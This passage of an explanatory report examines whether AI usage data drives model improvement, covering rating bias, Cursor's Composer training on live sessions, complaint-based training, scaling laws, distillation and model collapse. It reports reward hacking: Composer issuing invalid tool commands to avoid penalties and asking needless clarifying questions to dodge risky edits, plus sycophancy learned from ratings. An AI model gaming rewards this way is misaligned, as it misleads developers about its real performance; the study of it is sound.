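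Both cases show why collecting more ratings may not help, since more data reduces random error but not bias. Suppose users can't check the answer to a question, and 60% of them approve of a flattering wrong answer while 50% approve of a blunt correct one. With 20 ratings of each, the difference could easily be luck. With a million, the developer can be sure that people prefer the wrong answer, and training on the ratings will favour it more reliably. Ratings are useful for training where people can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, because approval then mostly matches correctness.

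OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy, allowing behaviour problems to block a release, and giving more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction. Most of these remedies rely on judgement other than users' ratings. Still, the company discovered how serious the problem was by watching people use the model, so use can help a developer find faults even when training directly on users' approval would be a mistake.

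### Signals tied to outcomes

A supporter of the data loop can reply that heart and thumb ratings are poor signals, and that developers should reward results instead. Whether a program runs, for example, doesn't depend on how polite the model was. Cursor has tried something close to this with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks.

Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor had added training on real user sessions because a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person giving the instructions is not. Cursor collects billions of tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) from these sessions, converts people's responses into rewards, adjusts the model and checks whether it has got worse. It can release a new version about every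 five hours.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users waited 10.3% less. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and a buggy edit can stay in the code for a long time. But these measures are harder to improve with flattery, because the programmer has to keep working with the code.

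Reward hacking still occurred. At first, Cursor threw out any training example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

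Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacking harder to get away with, because real users complain, while a simulated test only records a higher score. They say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is correct, but it depends on the reward matching what users want, and in both hacks it didn't. Engineers had to notice each mismatch and fix it. Outcome signals remove much of the bias towards pleasing people, but engineers have to maintain them constantly.

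Users' judgements may also become scarcer. Composer now receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect people to check in only every few hours or less often, and to judge a complete result when they do. Each judgement should be more informative, but there will be fewer for the same amount of computing. The amount of text that models process for customers is therefore a poor guide to how much they learn from those customers.

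Cursor attributes Composer's progress mainly to increased computing rather than to user data. When it announced a partnership with SpaceX on model training, it said that Composer 1.5 had scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold, that Composer 2 had added further pretraining, and that each increase in computing had produced a meaningfully more capable model. It also said that a lack of computing was holding it back. Cursor had a reason to stress chips while announcing a deal for them, but it also has an unusually fast loop for training on user data, and it did not name data as its bottleneck.

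### Learning from complaints

A rating or a keystroke shows whether a user liked an answer, while a written complaint may also explain what was wrong with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for such complaints in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of messages, users tried again with some feedback, for example by clarifying the request or asking for more detail. Only 1.25% of messages expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages were attempts to improve the answer.

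The team, based mainly at Meta, used these old logs to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They showed it an unsatisfactory answer with the user's complaint and had it write a new answer. If the new answer scored well enough, they trained the model to prefer it to the original. An OpenAI model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to the same users. Training raised Llama's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%.

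The complaints accounted for about six of the 20 points, according to a comparison in the same paper. When the researchers had Llama write new answers without seeing the complaint or the earlier attempt, the win rate still reached 46.3%, so about 14 points came from training on realistic requests with freshly written and filtered answers. The researchers also tried a version in which a reward model picked the best of 64 answers. Telling that reward model about each user's tastes made Llama's answers more personal, but it raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, only from 77.0% to 77.9%.

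The filter mattered even more. Training on complaints improved the user-based score by 23.4 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 without it. Raw conversations contain confused requests, harmful advice and people who contradict themselves. The filter used an existing reward model to separate good rewrites from bad ones, so much of the judgement about quality came from that model.

One finding is that training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from only ten people. A popular product would therefore have an advantage over a small one, at least in learning to suit different tastes.

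The strongest apparent support for the claim comes from an experiment on reasoning, in which training on comments from simulated users raised average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The comments pointed out mistakes without correcting them. To produce them, the researchers took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which human annotators had already marked each step as right or wrong, then generated remarks such as that step 3 seemed to contain an error. The experiment shows that feedback that locates a mistake can help a model reason better. It doesn't show that ordinary use would supply such feedback, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a hard problem often can't find the mistake. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a model that keeps learning from live conversations, but they didn't test one.

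### Who supplies the better answer

A developer who learns from a complaint that an answer was bad still needs a better answer to train on. At NVIDIA, employees rarely supplied one. In three months, they gave the assistant 729 thumbs-ups and 495 thumbs-downs. Of the negative ratings, 26 involved questions the system had sent to the wrong specialist component, and an estimated 16 involved questions it had reworded badly. The other 453 had different causes, which the team did not try to fix by training.

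Shukla and colleagues had an AI judge look for misrouted questions so that they could correct the routing. It flagged 140, but only 32 had actually been misrouted. They added these corrections to 729 existing examples, removed duplicates and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to replace one with 70 billion. The small model matched the large one's 96% accuracy and responded in less than a third of the time. The product became faster and cheaper to run, but no better at routing questions.

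For the reworded questions, the team had only four suitable errors, which came from four employees' bad experiences. A much larger model used these as patterns to write 5,000 artificial examples, so the employees' experiences set the topic but the larger model supplied nearly all the content. Training on most of the examples raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% on a held-back portion of the same artificial set, which may be weak evidence of accuracy on real questions.

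Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, compared different sources of that content more directly. Without using any customers' data, they trained an agent that operates a computer with a mouse, a keyboard and typed commands. A separate annotator model found tasks in instructional videos from sites such as YouTube and reconstructed the demonstrator's actions. It then broke the tasks into reusable operations and combined them into new tasks with automatic checks. When the agent failed a task, the annotator identified its first mistake and gave a hint, and the agent tried again from just before the mistake. After each round, the agent's remaining weaknesses guided the choice of new tasks.

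After three rounds on about 115,000 tasks in total and a final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent scored 80.2 on OSWorld Verified, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, up from 54.6 for the model it started from. On Agents' Last Exam, a harder benchmark, the score rose from 1.3 to 25.0. These gains are larger than any the companies reported from training on their users' behaviour, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

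The team also varied the annotator, and stronger annotators produced larger gains in every round. When each round's agent served as the annotator for the next, performance still improved, but Yu and colleagues describe those gains as relatively limited. Training on its own annotations could make the agent's existing behavior more reliable, but it gave the agent little new to learn.

Training one model on the output of another is called distillation, and it works best for developers who are behind. A company with a mediocre agent can improve it by training on the output of a better one, even if the company has no customers. The company with the best agent has no stronger model to train on, so it has to get better answers from experts, automatic checks or users who know something its model doesn't.

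## Limits on what usage data can add

Even a company that filters its users' conversations well gains less from each new one. A model learns very little from the millionth request for help with a cover letter that it didn't learn from the first thousand. The data loop depends heavily on how quickly these gains shrink, which researchers have measured fairly well for ordinary text.

### What a doubling of data buys

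Researchers score a language model's predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law after a model the team went on to train. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, write it as

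L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data. Both follow a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always reduces the data error by the same percentage.

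Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.285. Doubling the data therefore cuts the error due to limited data by about 18%, since 2^−0.285 is about 0.82. Halving that error takes about 11 times as much data, and halving it again takes about 130 times the original amount.

The effect on the total loss is smaller still. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens of text for each. The formula gives it a loss of 1.92, of which limited data accounts for only 0.14. Twice as much text would have cut the total by about 1.3%. The gain in ability could have been larger, because ability doesn't change in fixed proportion to loss, and a small fall in loss may bring a useful new skill.

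The exponent is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the results of 240 training runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They estimate β at 0.366, so doubling the data removes 22% of the error. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found almost the same percentage for another collection of web text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible curves fit the Chinchilla results better than the formula does, and that the data exponent seems to vary with model size. A reduction of about a fifth per doubling is still a reasonable summary for ordinary text.

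In the data loop, steady use therefore brings slowing progress. A company that collects the same number of conversations every year doubles its collection between the first year and the second. The next doubling takes two years, and the one after that takes four. The company would have to double its whole collection every year to remove a fifth of the remaining error each year, so use would have to keep doubling too. Four doublings would take ChatGPT from its 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about the population of the world, and further doublings would then require each person to use it more.

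The formula applies to extra data that resembles what the developer already has. A record of something new to the model, such as how an engineer traced a fault in a chip factory, could improve the model far more than an average record would.

### Search engines and online shops

Older systems that learn from use show a similar pattern. Bajari and colleagues examined Amazon's weekly forecasts of each product's sales. The forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, though the gains shrank. Adding more products to the data made little difference.

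A small search engine can match Google's results on some types of query with surprisingly little data. Rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in one set of search logs, explain most of the remaining gap between them. When economists gave a small engine more data about rare queries without changing its algorithm, its results improved. Data can therefore have sharply diminishing returns on any one question and still be valuable overall, because much of the traffic consists of questions that few people ask.

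In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He found that Google received far more queries than its competitors, and that the user data from those queries helped it improve its results. In 2025, he ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how much additional data would improve the relevance of search results. They concluded that giving Microsoft access to Google's click and query data may have only a limited effect on market shares.

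Much of Google's lead had little to do with quality. Allcott and colleagues report in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that about a third of users never think about which search engine they prefer. Of the people they told to use Microsoft's Bing for a while, 40% stayed with it, and 44% of those said they had forgotten to switch back. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they estimate that removing such obstacles to choice would double Bing's share. The feedback loop also depends on better products attracting more use, and these findings weaken that assumption.

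AI may benefit more from data than search engines do. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) point out that a company can copy a trained model at scale, and they assume that its training data does not lose value over time. A record of how someone solved a problem may also help a model with related problems, whereas a click on a search result mostly helps with the same query. Evidence from older products therefore can't establish how much usage data is worth to a language model.

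### Rivals with fewer users

A more direct test is whether AI developers with few users can keep up. If usage data were decisive, they should fall steadily further behind. Open-weight models are useful for this comparison because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models on their own computers without the developer seeing the conversations. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best models overall in 2026.

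Four months is a short lag given how many users the leaders have. But the comparison is rough. Some companies that publish open-weight models also run popular products, so they have users to learn from too. Followers also save time because the leader has already shown what works. When progress is fast, four months can also mean a considerable difference in ability.

Rivals may also benefit from the leaders' usage data through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. For example, a company might learn from thousands of programmers that a common bug fix causes trouble later, and train its model to suggest a better one. A rival can then ask that model for fixes and train its own model on the answers, so that it learns to suggest the better fix without the rival ever seeing the programmers' conversations.

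Training on a larger model's outputs may take much less computing power than learning from scratch. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that smaller companies can effectively multiply their computing power severalfold this way. It also reports that Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing so illicitly. Anthropic competes with all three, so its accusation is not independent evidence of how much they gained.

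Distillation fits the pattern of a short but persistent lag. A rival needs access to a model before it can copy the model's answers, and then needs time to collect them and train on them. It can also miss abilities that don't appear in the answers it collects. But the lag would look much the same if followers were mainly reading published research, hiring the leaders' staff or buying training data from the same suppliers. Trajectory Labs, for example, builds training environments for several frontier AI companies. Isolating the effect of distillation would require comparing developers that train on rivals' outputs with developers that have similar computing budgets but don't.

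The short lag counts against the idea that the company with the most users will pull away from its rivals. It counts less against the claim that use drives AI progress in general, because lessons that leak to rivals still improve models. Such leaks may even speed up the whole field, as in the earlier example of two linked laboratories, but they reduce the leader's reward for collecting data.

### Better data and more data

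Diminishing returns would matter less if developers could keep finding better kinds of data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what the field counts as algorithmic progress is progress in data. For example, if a developer cleans its training text and then needs half as much computing to reach the same score, a measure that tracks only computing will record a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

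In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended a balance between model size and training text that favoured large models. The Chinchilla results later favoured smaller models and more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much computing a developer saves by switching from the first balance to the second. The saving counts as algorithmic progress, but it comes from using more data for the same computing budget.

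If Millidge is right, data contributes much more to AI progress than the usual accounts suggest, but that data need not come from users. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. By some guesses, they also use around 20% of their computing to generate data themselves. Companies with hundreds of millions of users would be unlikely to spend so much if their logs already contained the data they needed.

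They often lack a record of expert work. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck in building training environments. His company makes tasks that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Writing these tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. He added that trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop".

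Some of this expertise could come from AI use at work. Farboodi and colleagues cite a news report that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of how professionals handle daily work on their devices. Records from AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, could also capture expertise. A chat about a tax return shows what someone asked, while an agent's record may show which documents it opened, where it went wrong and whether the accountant accepted the result. A few thousand such records from a specialised field could be more useful than a million ordinary chats.

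How much of this data AI will need is disputed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI researchers to find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples, and expects spending to overcome shortages of data. Transformer gives the example of a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours, with much less data than the robotaxi company Waymo needed. An AI that learned as efficiently might practise mostly on artificial tasks and use a small amount of real experience to check its progress. The comparison somewhat understates how much experience the teenager needs, because a new driver has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

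Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, doubts that better learning methods would be enough. Much of what an AI researcher needs to know is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he thinks collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use such data.

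If Davidson is right, AI could improve very quickly, but customers' data would matter less and less because models would need so little of it. If Reed is right, using AI in real offices and factories might be the only way to collect the data it needs, and progress could then go no faster than people could gather useful experience.

### What happens when models learn from models

Wide use of AI also changes the older source of training data, the writing that people publish. Language models produce a growing share of online text, so developers who collect it will train new models on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that this can lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the last and reflects the original data less accurately. Rare material disappears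 first. Later, the output becomes so uniform that it hardly resembles what people wrote.

The main cause is chance. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular fact. A model learns this frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The probability that none mentions the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the fact is missing, later models can't recover it from the generated text. If it survives, it can be lost the same way in the next generation. After enough generations, there is a 99.9% chance that the fact has disappeared and a 0.1% chance that every sentence mentions it.

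Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for numbers. Each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one. Over many generations, the curve's spread shrinks to zero while its distance from the original data grows without limit. Real models also introduce errors because they may be too simple to represent the data and because training is imperfect.

The team also took a language model with 125 million parameters, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, and then trained each successor on text generated by the model before it. The later models still learned part of the task but performed worse, and they began to produce sequences that the original model would never have produced. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

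In these tests, most or all of the original data disappeared after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when developers keep the old data and add the new. They used a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. If the first generation has an error of e, replacing the data every time gives the nth generation an error of

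n × e

If the data accumulates, the error is

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are. This is because the noise each generation adds affects a shrinking share of the data, and its effect on the error is the square of that share. The second generation's new data makes up half of the total, the third's makes up a third, and so on.

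The table shows the error as a multiple of the first generation's. In the middle row, each generation receives a larger set of artificial data than the last but none of the older data.

| What each generation trains on | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10 | 100 |
| Only the last model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and every model's output | 1.55 | 1.63 |

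Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models of up to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Predictions worsened over the generations when new stories replaced the old ones, but held steady or improved slightly when the stories accumulated. For a system that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the system seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

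For use to drive capability, the system has to improve, so preventing collapse isn't enough. In the statistical model, accumulated data never reduces the error below its starting level, and a hundred generations of artificial data leave the system somewhat worse than the original data alone.

Later theory gives more reason for caution. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that learn to predict a value from examples. It showed that even 1% of artificial data can stop larger training sets from improving performance, and that larger models sometimes make the problem worse. This is compatible with a limit on the error, because the limit can still be too high. As with users' ratings, collecting more data doesn't remove a systematic mistake. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that artificial data can also change the scaling law,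 so that extra data helps less than the original exponent predicts, and can make models lose skills.

To avoid the worst of this, developers can use the text they collected before language models became popular and discard material that looks poor. *Position* (2025), which reviews the different meanings of model collapse, considers it unlikely that AI text online will make future models useless. It expects some rare material to disappear, though how much is unclear. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) adds that earlier proofs that training remains stable assume a growing supply of real data and a fairly simple kind of model.

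Model collapse also depends on a later model learning from unchecked output. Transformer describes how AI companies have a model create many mathematics problems and keep only the ones that pass a check. The check rejects wrong answers, so the next model learns from more reliable data than a random sample of its predecessor's output. People do some of this filtering too when they publish the best of several drafts. In fields without a good check, such as history or medical advice, a plausible mistake is more likely to end up in the training data.

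### Fewer questions in public

AI use may also reduce how much people write. Programmers once took many of their problems to Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answered questions and voted on the answers. *Generative AI and Data Quality*, a 2026 economics paper by Cai, cites research finding that language models such as ChatGPT have reduced human contributions to such sites. It also cites a study that found a growing amount of AI text on Wikipedia, often of poor quality.

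The paper repeats a projection from the European Union's police agency that AI could eventually produce up to 90% of online content. That share is a poor guide to what future models will learn from, because developers choose their training text. A billion AI-written advertisements may have less effect on future models than a small decline in the number of good answers to difficult programming questions.

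Many people now ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked in public, so the developer can see them but the public can't. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interactions with AI to become more valuable as AI-generated text spreads on the web. This would favour companies with many users over developers that rely on public text.

Private conversations with a chatbot are a poor replacement for public answers. On Stack Overflow, an experienced programmer might explain why the obvious solution fails, and others could correct the explanation. In a chatbot's logs, the explanation comes from the model, and the user rarely supplies a better one. A company could therefore gain exclusive access to more questions while experts wrote fewer answers.

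### When AI's own work becomes the data

Cai uses an economic model to study what happens when businesses replace people with AI and future AI learns from the results. In the model, both people and AI try to judge something that keeps changing, such as what customers want. People rely on public information and their own observations. AI can also draw on records of past decisions, so it often decides better. But because its decisions rely on those records, they add less new information for future systems to learn from.

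In the model, each source of information has a precision, meaning how closely it tracks the truth. Let s be the precision of the public information, h that of a person's own observations, a that of the AI's own observations and r that of past records. When making a decision, a person gives new observations a weight of h/(s + h), and the AI gives them a weight of a/(s + a + r). The value of a decision as future data depends on the square of that weight. If all four precisions are equal, the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, and their squares are 1/4 and 1/9. The AI's decision is then worth less than half as much as the person's to anyone learning from it, even though both observed the world equally well.

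Replacing people with AI lowers the quality of future data whenever

a/h < (s + r)/s

When records are better, AI has to contribute more of its own to avoid lowering the quality of future data, because good records make AI more dependent on them.

If AI's data is much better than people's, growth can be self-reinforcing, because wider use improves the data, which improves AI and encourages still wider use. Cai illustrates this with Go, assuming that AI's observations are 100 times as informative as people's. In that simulation, a 5% fall in the cost of AI is enough to move the economy from no AI use to complete use. If the two kinds of data are similar, the system settles at a single level.

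If AI generates much worse data than people do, its use can rise and fall in cycles. When the data is good, AI is attractive and businesses replace people with AI. The quality of new data then falls, AI performs worse, and some businesses return to human workers. Those workers' decisions improve the data, and the cycle starts again.

Cai represents today's generative AI by setting the quality of AI's own information at 8% of the quality of people's information. In the resulting simulation, AI takes over nearly all production at first, but AI's share falls back to between 70% and 75% as the data worsens.

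The 8% figure is weak evidence about language models. It comes from a 2023 experiment with image generators trained only on the output of earlier ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error keeps growing under this kind of training, which developers have good reasons to avoid. Cai chose the mildest deterioration among the studies considered, but all of them used artificial data in this way. The simulation also holds everything else about AI constant, including the methods developers use to learn from data. It is mainly useful for showing that wider use can reduce the quality of the data that later systems learn from.

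*Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) treats the trade-off as one between price and accuracy. In its model, AI-made data is cheap but raises the rate of errors in production, while data from real business activity costs more and improves quality. Competing firms use too little of both kinds, whereas Cai concludes that a competitive market uses too much AI when AI lowers the quality of data, and recommends taxing it. The papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about who pays for data and who benefits, and neither measures this in an actual AI market.

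Farboodi and colleagues make the more favourable assumption that every task, whether done by a person or a machine, produces data that makes machines better at it. In their model, businesses use whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine, so workers' data helps to train the machines that replace them.

Whether machines eventually do every task depends partly on how easily the economy can do without any one of them. If the economy needs every task, people keep doing the ones machines are bad at, which produces the data machines need to improve. If customers can switch to things machines already do well, production and data may both concentrate on those things, and some tasks can remain with people permanently. Automation can still spread to those tasks if data from one task helps machines with related ones. However, if data mostly helps within a small group of tasks, machines may take over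 that group quickly while most of the economy still depends on people.

Automation takes a long time even when it is eventually complete. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do follows a power law in time. If the share fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, going from 20% to 10% would take as long as it took to reach 20%. People would still do some tasks that machines could do, because using scarce computing power on them would cost more than paying a person.

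The result changes if the economy invests some of its output in more machines. Growth in the model then becomes explosive, reaching infinity in finite time, even if extra data has steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Diminishing returns to data therefore do not by themselves rule out acceleration, if the data keeps its value and people keep investing.

Much of the disagreement with Cai is about how useful a record of AI's work is as data. Farboodi and colleagues count a record as useful whether a person or a machine did the task, while Cai discounts records of a machine's work because the machine was mostly repeating what earlier records contained. Farboodi and colleagues' assumption seems closer to the truth for a program that has passed thorough tests, since the result shows that the program works whoever wrote it. Cai's assumption seems closer for a market forecast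 that nobody checks against later sales.

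## Agents that learn on the job and pool what they learn

Records of AI's work would be far more useful if the AI learned from each job as a person does. A new accountant makes mistakes, sees the results and is noticeably better after six months, but a deployed model usually starts its thousandth job with the same parameters as its first. AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting skills after release without a full retraining. Copies of a model with this ability could also share what they learned. This is the strongest version of the claim that growing use improves AI, because customers' ordinary work would itself make the AI more capable.

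### One model in every job

In a June essay, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued that copies of a model would spread through the economy and each learn its job the way people do. Unlike people, the copies could combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

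In November 2025 Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever had just compared the AI he has in mind to a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't yet know much. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error as it learned to be, say, a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether deploying it widely would cause an intelligence explosion. Sutskever answered that rapid economic growth was likely, though he found its speed hard to predict. He neither adopted nor rejected Patel's argument about merging.

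Patel's argument depends on four conditions. Copies of the model must learn a job from ordinary experience, without engineers designing training for each task. Customers must use copies for many kinds of work. Someone must merge the lessons into one model without losing them. And the merged model must do the work better than people, since a model that did every job as well as an average employee would only match what people can already do collectively. Patel's conclusion is most plausible if knowledge of one trade helps with others, so that a model that has learned from work in hospitals, insurers and drug companies can detect things that no specialist would.

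AI can improve this way without rewriting its own code. The learning algorithm can stay the same because the improvement is in the skills stored in the parameters, much as a surgeon is better at 50 than at 30 with nearly the same brain. The AI only has to be good at learning ordinary jobs, whereas Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments require it to be good at designing AI. Pooled learning would strengthen the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe as running through economic output and data. It could carry AI past human level even without any acceleration, if a fixed number of copies kept learning for long enough.

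In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a reason to think that copies of a model can merge what they learn. A digital model can run as identical copies on many machines. Thousands of copies can each study different data, then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. Knowledge that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, as a brain's does, is lost when that hardware fails. A learner can acquire it only by imitating the teacher's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

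In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that AI agents need to learn from their own experience because developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. They add that any fixed method of generating artificial data stops helping once the model improves past a certain point, while experience remains useful because a stronger agent attempts harder things and meets new difficulties. They expect agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, as animals do, whereas today's chatbots have short conversations and retain little from them.

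### Four thousand years a day

Suppose a million copies each work eight hours a day, for a total of 8 million hours. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the copies collect 4,000 person-years of experience every day, or a hundred 40-year careers. If they were spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, they would gather a career's worth of experience in each one every ten days.

The world's workers, who number over three billion, together gain roughly two thousand times as much experience in a year as the million copies would. The copies' advantage is that they could pool their experience.

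Much of the pooled experience would be repetition, though. Patel, as quoted by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, says that each of the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn a great deal from deployment and the next 1,000 less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that none of the others had seen, and suspects that the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies. If the gains followed the power law that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text, a fleet of fixed size would halve the error left after its first day's work by day 11, but would need about four years to cut it to an eighth. Nobody has shown that experience of work has the same exponent as text.

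The reader replied that many jobs have long tails of unusual cases, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would see something important and new. Pooling would help most with these rare cases. Suppose a kind of accounting fraud turns up once in 10,000 person-years. An accountant has about a 0.4% chance of meeting it in a 40-year career. If the million copies were all accountants, together they would meet it 146 times in a year.

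Whether they learned anything from those cases depends on how much a model gets out of each one. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says current models are worse than people at learning on the job in two ways. They learn less from each experience, and they are less reliable at telling whether their own work went well, especially once training rewards them for saying that it did. He thinks both are matters of degree and are improving. The degree matters because if a model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same lesson, the day's 4,000 person-years would teach it only as much as a person learns in four years.

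Greenblatt also estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. He expected that AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷ operations, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If a machine could learn as efficiently as the best human learners with no more computation than a brain uses, developers would already have enough chips for vastly superhuman AI. The rise that Patel describes could be much slower if learning that efficiently needs much more computation.

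Patel's own account of why jobs are hard to automate is another reason to expect less from pooling. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel sided with the biologist, because a laboratory would not find it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for its particular way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task. He argues that most jobs depend heavily on such local skills. If he is right, much of what a copy learns in one laboratory is of little use in the next, and merging it into every other copy gains little. Continual learning could then have enormous economic value even if pooling added only modestly to it.

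Suppose that 5% of the experience is new, a fifth of that has a clear outcome, and clients let the developer use half of what remains. With these invented figures, the developer would still have 20 person-years of usable experience a day. This estimate is probably too high because it treats the three conditions as independent, when unusual work is often the hardest to judge and the most confidential.

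### Ways to make a lesson last

The simplest method is to have the agent write notes and read them before the next job. Notes take effect at once, and people can read, correct or delete them. They can also be copied to any number of agents at almost no cost. A note works as well as a memory for keeping a fact, such as which manager has to approve large invoices.

Skills are harder to write down. Patel compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the session summary had left out the reason for the change. A longer summary would have helped in that case, but it would not help much with a skill that nobody can describe.

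With retrieval, a system has less need to choose what to keep, because it stores complete records of past work. When a new task arrives, it searches those records and shows the model the relevant ones. The model still has to recognise that an old case is relevant and work out the lesson again each time.

The developer has to change the model's parameters to turn records into skill. One way is to collect the records centrally and retrain the model at intervals. A commenter on Patel's June essay, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, expects this to begin as a weekly round of additional training that includes data from real jobs, then become daily, and later develop into something more elegant. Cursor's Composer already works somewhat like this, though in only one occupation.

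In the most ambitious approach, each copy changes its own parameters as it works. Workday, a business software company, quotes Hinton as saying that current models lack "fast weights", connections that adapt within a task and then fade. These would help a copy learn during a job, but retaining what it learned would still require a slower process. A provider that let every client's copy develop separately would also have to store and run a different model for each client.

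Today's products rely mainly on notes, retrieval and periodic retraining. None of those described so far learns an arbitrary new job from experience and then passes the skill to copies at other companies.

### Merging a million sets of changes

To see how Hinton's averaging works, suppose one connection has a strength of 0.50 in two identical copies of a model. After studying different data, one copy would raise it by 0.04 and the other would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both set it to 0.51 and are identical again. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes his estimate that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. That is about 125 gigabytes, which a data centre can move in seconds or minutes.

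Developers routinely use this method to train large models, and Hinton says it is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The copies in a training run never drift far apart because they synchronise constantly, but copies that spent months learning different jobs might. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) explains that averaging makes sense only if the models are extremely similar, because the same ability can sit in different places in two networks. If one copy uses a certain unit for dates and another uses it for currencies, the average may represent neither.

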